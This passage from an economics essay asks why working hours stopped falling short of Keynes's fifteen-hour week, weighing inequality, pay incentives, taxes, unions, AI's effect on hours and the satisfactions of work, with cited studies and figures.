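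Employers have a reason to prefer long hours. Recruiting and training a worker costs about the same whether that person works 15 hours or 40, so a firm that replaced two 30-hour workers with four 15-hour ones would double those costs. Oh and colleagues include these fixed costs in a model in which employers set hours and must also pay enough to discourage slacking. The firm chooses longer hours than its workers want when the fixed costs are large enough, but can choose shorter hours than they want when the costs are small, so the theory supports Schor only under some conditions.

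In trials of the four-day week, employers gave workers time instead of money. Fan, Schor and colleagues, in *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers’ Well-Being* (July 2025), followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six English-speaking countries. The organisations first reorganised their work to make it more efficient, then ran a four-day week for six months without cutting pay. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and mental and physical health improved. Workers at 12 companies that kept their normal schedules showed no such pattern.

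The gains were greatest among people whose week shrank by eight hours or more, according to Gizmodo. In Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*, Fan said she had wondered whether rushing to fit five days' work into four would make people more stressed, but their stress fell. After a year most of the benefits remained, but job satisfaction had begun to slip back, possibly because people get used to free time as they do to cars.

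The results are hard to generalise because the organisations volunteered. HealthDay reports that the researchers acknowledged these employers were already interested in a four-day week and may have cared more than others about their staff's well-being. The workers also knew what the trial was for, and some of the improvement may have come from the reorganisation rather than the day off.

Even if the benefits are entirely real, the trials do not show that workers would give up income for leisure, because nobody had to lose pay or fall behind the neighbours. In the two-household example, a family that could cut its hours without losing pay would do so at once. The trials do suggest that some employers had been keeping people at work longer than necessary, which supports the part of Schor's account about employers. A four-day week of eight-hour days is still 32 hours, more than twice what Keynes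 proposed.

Stiglitz extends the idea of adaptation to tastes, arguing that people learn to enjoy what they do more of, whether that is buying goods or taking time off. Two similar societies can therefore develop different preferences for goods and leisure, as he thinks America and Europe have. Advertising favours goods because firms profit from promoting products they control, and they have less reason to promote the world's music and art, much of which is in the public domain.

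### Why hours fell before 1970

People compared themselves with others before 1970 too, and hours were falling then. Veblen published his book in 1899, and the American working week kept shrinking for another seventy years. People also formed habits before 1970, and cars and telephones spread while the week grew shorter. Friedman raises the same problem with explanations based on social custom, since customs that had adjusted to shrinking weeks for more than a century would have had to become rigid quite suddenly. Stiglitz concedes that the relative-consumption theory does not explain why Americans should care more about comparison than Europeans do.

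Inequality is the obvious candidate for what else changed. In Bowles and Park's formula, comparison with the rich shortens the working week when the gap between them and everyone else narrows, and lengthens it when the gap widens. The share of income going to the richest fell in many countries for much of the twentieth century before rising again. Frank adds that people mostly compare themselves with others on similar incomes, and that inequality has grown within these groups too. Among American dentists, engineers and estate agents, most of the income growth went to the top fifth, so the rest fell behind the people they were likely to compare themselves with.

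The rise in top incomes coincided only roughly with the end of the decline in working hours. American top incomes began to pull away in the early 1980s. Annual hours per worker in *Varieties of the rat race* fell until about 1980, which fits, but the working week in Friedman's figures had levelled off a decade earlier. In Europe, top income shares began to rise in the mid-1990s or early 2000s, and average hours per worker levelled off in the 2000s, although German hours kept falling.

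Friedman treats comparison, habit and network effects as secondary explanations. He thinks they explain why American families whose incomes had almost stopped growing in the 1970s did not use any of the small gains they still made to take more time off.

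## Inequality, pay and the satisfaction of working

Friedman's main explanation is that most American families never became as rich as Keynes expected. Between 1947 and 1973 the median family's income grew by 2.8 per cent a year after inflation, faster than Keynes's forecast required. From 1973 to 2012 it grew by only 0.3 per cent a year, as a growing share of the gains went to people who were already well off. The working week stopped shrinking at about the time this slowdown began.

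Hourly pay followed a similar path. In 2013 dollars, the average wage of non-supervisory workers outside farming rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, then fell to $20.13 by 2013. People whose hourly pay has stopped rising cannot take more time off without earning less. Friedman calculates that if the median family's income grew for a century at its average rate for 1947 to 2012, it would end up just over three and a half times as high, slightly below the bottom of Keynes's range.

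Incomes have since recovered, but hours have hardly changed. According to the US Census Bureau, median household income rose by about a fifth after inflation between 2012 and 2019, although changes to the survey account for some of that. Annual hours per worker were slightly higher in 2019 than in 2010. This is weak evidence against Friedman, because in 2012 the median family's income was still more than 8 per cent below its 2007 peak, so much of the later growth only restored lost income, and part-timers who had wanted full-time jobs were finding them again.

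Even if Friedman is right, stagnant incomes explain less than half of the shortfall. If the American working week had kept shrinking after 1970 as fast as it did in the previous forty years, it would reach about 29 or 30 hours in 2030, still nearly twice what Keynes suggested.

### Who works the longest hours

The labour economist Richard Freeman also blames inequality, but for a different reason. In his *Revisiting Keynes* chapter, "Why Do We Work More Than Keynes Expected?", he argues that unequal pay raises the reward for an extra hour of work. A worker gains little by staying late if everyone earns about the same, but it may be worth staying late unpaid if a promotion would double her salary. Bonuses, commissions and contests for promotion add to the incentive. Unlike a general rise in wages, a wider pay gap rewards effort without making the average worker richer, so no income effect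 encourages people to work less.

Friedman's argument that hours stayed long because incomes stagnated implies that high earners, whose incomes did grow, should have cut their hours. Freeman's argument that hours stayed long because effort pays implies that high earners should work the most. The evidence on this point favours Freeman. The poor once worked longer than the rich, but he reports that this reversed in the United States in the second half of the twentieth century, much as it has between the least and most educated men in Britain.

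The people who did get as rich as Keynes predicted did not take the leisure he expected, which is a difficulty for Friedman's argument. Stagnant pay may well explain why ordinary workers' hours stayed level, but it is hard to be confident that the median family would have taken that leisure with the same money.

The low paid often have the opposite problem. Freeman thinks they struggle to find enough work to earn a decent living, and Beckmannshagen and Schroeder (2022), in *Earnings Inequality and Working Hours Mismatch*, found that employees on low hourly wages work fewer hours than they want. The link between high pay and long hours may therefore reflect what employers offer as well as what workers choose. An article in ProMarket on a study of four countries reports that the link grew stronger for men in France and Germany, but does not establish whether choice or constraint explains this.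 Work has not been shared out as Keynes assumed it would be, since the people with the most money also work the most.

Freeman's best evidence comes from *The Incentive for Working Hard* (2000), in which he and Linda Bell compared the United States with Germany, where pay is more equal. In both countries, people worked longer in occupations with more unequal pay. Bell and Freeman also followed individuals over time and found that longer hours led to higher wages and better chances of promotion later. An American who went from 2,000 hours a year to 2,200 could expect future wages about 1 per cent higher, according to NBER's *More Working Hours Raise Future Earnings* (2001). If the rise lasted ten years, it would be worth about as much as the pay for the extra 200 hours. The return per hour is also about the same as for education, since a year of full-time study takes some 1,000 hours and raises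 earnings by about 5 per cent.

Ambitious people may both work longer and win more promotions, which would make the return to longer hours look larger than it is. The comparison between occupations has a similar weakness, because law or finance may attract people who like long hours. Still, these findings concern workers' own careers, so they support an explanation of long hours that does not depend on status spending.

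Freeman adds two pressures that Keynes did not foresee. Computers let people take work home, and in 2004 about 10.2 million Americans reported doing an average of 6.8 hours of unpaid work there on top of their paid job. Competition from low-wage countries also weakened unions that had won shorter hours. In 2006 the German union IG Metall agreed to lengthen Volkswagen's 29-hour week to up to 33 or 34 hours without extra pay, in return for a promise to keep production in Germany.

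### Why Americans work more than Europeans

*Work and Leisure in the U.S. and Europe* (Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote, 2005) reports that around 2005, people of working age, including those without jobs, averaged 25.1 hours of paid work a week in the United States, 18.7 in Germany and 18.0 in France. Bell and Freeman attribute the gap between the United States and Germany to rewards for effort. Research described on VoxEU, an economics website, also found that differences in the rewards for promotion and better jobs can account for the gap between the United States and Europe. Other economists have blamed taxes, tastes, or unions and labour law.

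The case for taxes comes from Edward Prescott. Prescott, in *Why do Americans Work so Much More than Europeans?*, found that marginal tax rates, the share of each extra dollar or euro of earnings that goes in tax, account for most of the differences in work among the seven largest rich economies. His result relies on the same Cobb-Douglas preferences under which a wage rise leaves hours unchanged. A tax works differently from a wage cut if the government returns the money. Suppose it takes a share t of earnings and gives it all back as benefits or services that people value like cash. The average person then keeps (1 − t)w from each hour and receives twh whatever they do. Treating that as unearned income gives

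h = aT − (1 − a)th/(1 − t),

which simplifies to

h = aT(1 − t)/(1 − at).

Someone who would work 48 hours without the tax works about 35 hours at a tax rate of 40 per cent and 26 at 60 per cent, roughly the American and German rates in Prescott's calculation. Hours are about a quarter lower at the higher rate, close to the actual gap between the two countries.

The fit is impressive, but it requires people to respond very strongly to incentives. Alesina and colleagues collected estimates going back to the 1930s and found that men's hours barely change when their pay does, while women's change much more. Taxes could therefore explain the whole gap in hours between American and European married women, but at most half of the overall gap. The timing also fits poorly. European hours fell steadily from the mid-1970s, while most of the tax increases came before the late 1980s. France introduced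 its 35-hour week in 2000, when taxes were not rising.

Prescott's model also implies that a 10 per cent increase in unearned income should cut hours by nearly 8 per cent. Alesina and colleagues cite two studies of windfalls, one of modest lottery prizes and one of inheritances, which estimated cuts of only 0.3 and 1.1 per cent. These small estimates are also a problem for Becker and Rayo, who attribute the leisure of Keynes's gentlemen to their unearned income. But a modest prize is much smaller than a landed estate, and winners whose jobs have fixed hours may have no easy way to work slightly less.

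The French economist Olivier Blanchard drew attention to Europeans' choice of leisure over income. That choice describes the gap between European and American working hours but does not explain it, because Europeans would have had to acquire their taste for leisure quite suddenly in the 1970s.

Alesina and colleagues attribute most of the gap in working hours between the United States and Europe to unions and labour law. When economic shocks hit European industry in the 1970s, unions in shrinking firms tried to save their members' jobs by sharing out the work, under slogans such as "work less, work all". They also demanded higher hourly pay to protect incomes, which made it harder for firms to keep everyone on. The policy does not seem to have raised employment, but it did shorten hours. Legally required holidays alone account for 80 per cent of the transatlantic difference in weeks worked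 and 30 per cent of the difference in total work. American law guaranteed no paid leave, while French law guaranteed 25 days and German law 20, which collective agreements raised to almost 30.

Countries with strong unions also tend to have high taxes, so comparing countries at a single date cannot separate the effects of each. When Alesina and colleagues followed countries over time, the apparent effect of taxes on working hours disappeared once they allowed for union membership or labour regulation. Unions and labour law are therefore the best-supported explanation, though taxes also had some effect on married women's hours. Tastes may have changed afterwards, once more people had time off together.

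Mandatory holidays do not seem to have harmed Europeans. Alesina and colleagues compared holiday laws between countries and over time, and found that people with more required holiday were slightly happier. They warn that this finding is a long way from a policy recommendation. It still suggests that some Americans might welcome shorter hours if everyone had them, although adopting German hours would take the United States less than halfway to a fifteen-hour week.

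### Sharing the work that remains

Some business leaders expect AI to shorten the working week where earlier technology did not. *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026) reports that Bill Gates has floated a two-day week and that Jamie Dimon, head of JPMorgan Chase, predicts a week of three and a half or four days within a few decades. The economist Dean Baker argues more carefully, in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang* (2026), that a huge rise in productivity need not destroy jobs, because governments can cut hours instead. In his example, 150 million Americans each work 1,200 hours a year instead of 1,800 and produce the same output. That would require output per hour to rise by half, not by the third he states. A rise of a third would bring the year down to 1,350 hours, about the German level, and only if workers took the whole gain as time off rather than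 income.

So far, AI has saved some workers time without clearly shortening their week. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found longer hours and less leisure in jobs more exposed to AI. Moving to a highly exposed job added about 3.5 hours a week, according to Emory Business' *Artificial Intelligence and the Extended Workday* (2025). Most of those years came before chatbots, and Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that AI's positive effect on American hours weakened markedly once large language models arrived. Some of the time saved goes on leisure at work, which statistics on hours miss. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that this leisure rose among users by 1.3 percentage points of working time, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. The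 savings are also very uneven. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed Americans in the summer of 2026 and found that 9 per cent of workers accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. These figures give no reason to expect that everyone's week would shrink equally if employers needed less labour as a result.

Keynes expected the demand for labour to fall by a few hours for everyone. According to Friedman, the British economist James Meade suggested in 1965 that highly profitable automated industries would instead need only a small proportion of the population. The rest would compete for other jobs and drive wages down, until many of them worked as butlers, footmen and kitchen maids for the owners of the machines. They might work very long hours. Friedman finds Meade's outcome more likely than Keynes's, because a fifteen-hour week can support a family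 only if hourly pay is high, and it is unclear what would keep pay high once employers needed so little labour.

Robert Solow reaches a similar conclusion from Keynes's own premises. If machines do nearly everything and people have almost all the goods they want, one more hour of work adds little to output, so wages may make up only a small part of national income, and most of the rest would go to the owners of capital. Solow therefore thinks that ownership would have to spread to everyone, perhaps through compulsory saving, larger pension funds or a universal dividend. That would give ordinary workers the kind of income that Keynes's gentlemen had, and without that income the fifteen-hour week looks more like underemployment than a reward for growth.

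### Company, challenge and purpose

Freeman suspects that many people would want to work more than fifteen hours a week almost whatever their circumstances, whereas Keynes thought three hours a day would be enough. People meet friends at work, and 40 to 60 per cent of American workers have dated someone from their office. Many people also work for charities without pay. In surveys of happiness, unemployment is among the strongest predictors of unhappiness, with a larger effect than income.

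Edmund Phelps puts more weight on challenge. In "Corporatism and Keynes", his chapter in *Revisiting Keynes*, he argues that people need new problems to solve and new skills to master, and that most have to find these in a career because few can keep supplying them for themselves. As economies advance, more jobs offer such challenges, so people who cut their hours drastically would give up one of the main benefits of growth. Phelps thinks that people with exhausting hours work less as they get richer, but stop cutting their hours before they lose the challenge. He calls the survival of the long week strong evidence for this, but the long week is what he is trying to explain, and pay incentives or labour law could also explain it.

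Keynes granted that people want some work. To explain why they work 35 hours a week, Freeman and Phelps need to show that the hours after the fifteenth are satisfying too, since someone could enjoy the first fifteen for their own sake and work the next twenty for the money. The misery of the unemployed does not show this, because it compares having a job with having none, and most unemployed people did not choose to be out of work. Freeman accepts that the last hour people choose to work must be less enjoyable than leisure, since they stop when the pay no longer makes up the difference.

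One large British study suggests that people need very little work for their well-being. *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (2019), by Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues, used a household survey that followed people for several years. People's mental health improved when they went from having no job to working eight hours a week or less, and longer hours brought no clear further benefit. The result might not hold for everyone, because those who take very short jobs may be people whom short hours suit, such as students or parents, but it still fits Keynes's guess better than Freeman's.

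In a 2018 survey of 3,000 employees in eight countries, Schawbel asked how many days a week they would like to work if their pay stayed the same. Only 4 per cent said none, while 34 per cent chose four days and 28 per cent chose five. Since they would lose no pay by working less, this is some evidence that people value working well over fifteen hours a week. But they may have chosen something close to the week they already worked, or been thinking of their chances of promotion. Similarly, people who win lottery prizes or inherit money work only a little less afterwards, perhaps because they like their jobs or perhaps because they are used to them.

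Friedman further objects that jobs were improving long before hours stopped falling. In 1870 a quarter of American workers were farmers and another fifth were hired farm labourers. Fewer than 5 per cent were professionals or managers, a share that rose to 11 per cent by 1940 and to more than a third by the time he wrote. Safety laws made factories less dangerous as well. If better jobs made people want to work longer, hours should have levelled off gradually, but they kept falling until about 1970. Friedman also considers whether Americans came to rely on work for the companionship they once found in churches and clubs, but he finds too little evidence on when this happened.

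Phelps could answer that people cut their hours only until they begin to miss the stimulation of work, so the decline could stop without any sudden change in the jobs themselves. If so, hours should stop falling at a similar point in countries with similar jobs, but German hours fell below the American level decades ago and are still falling.
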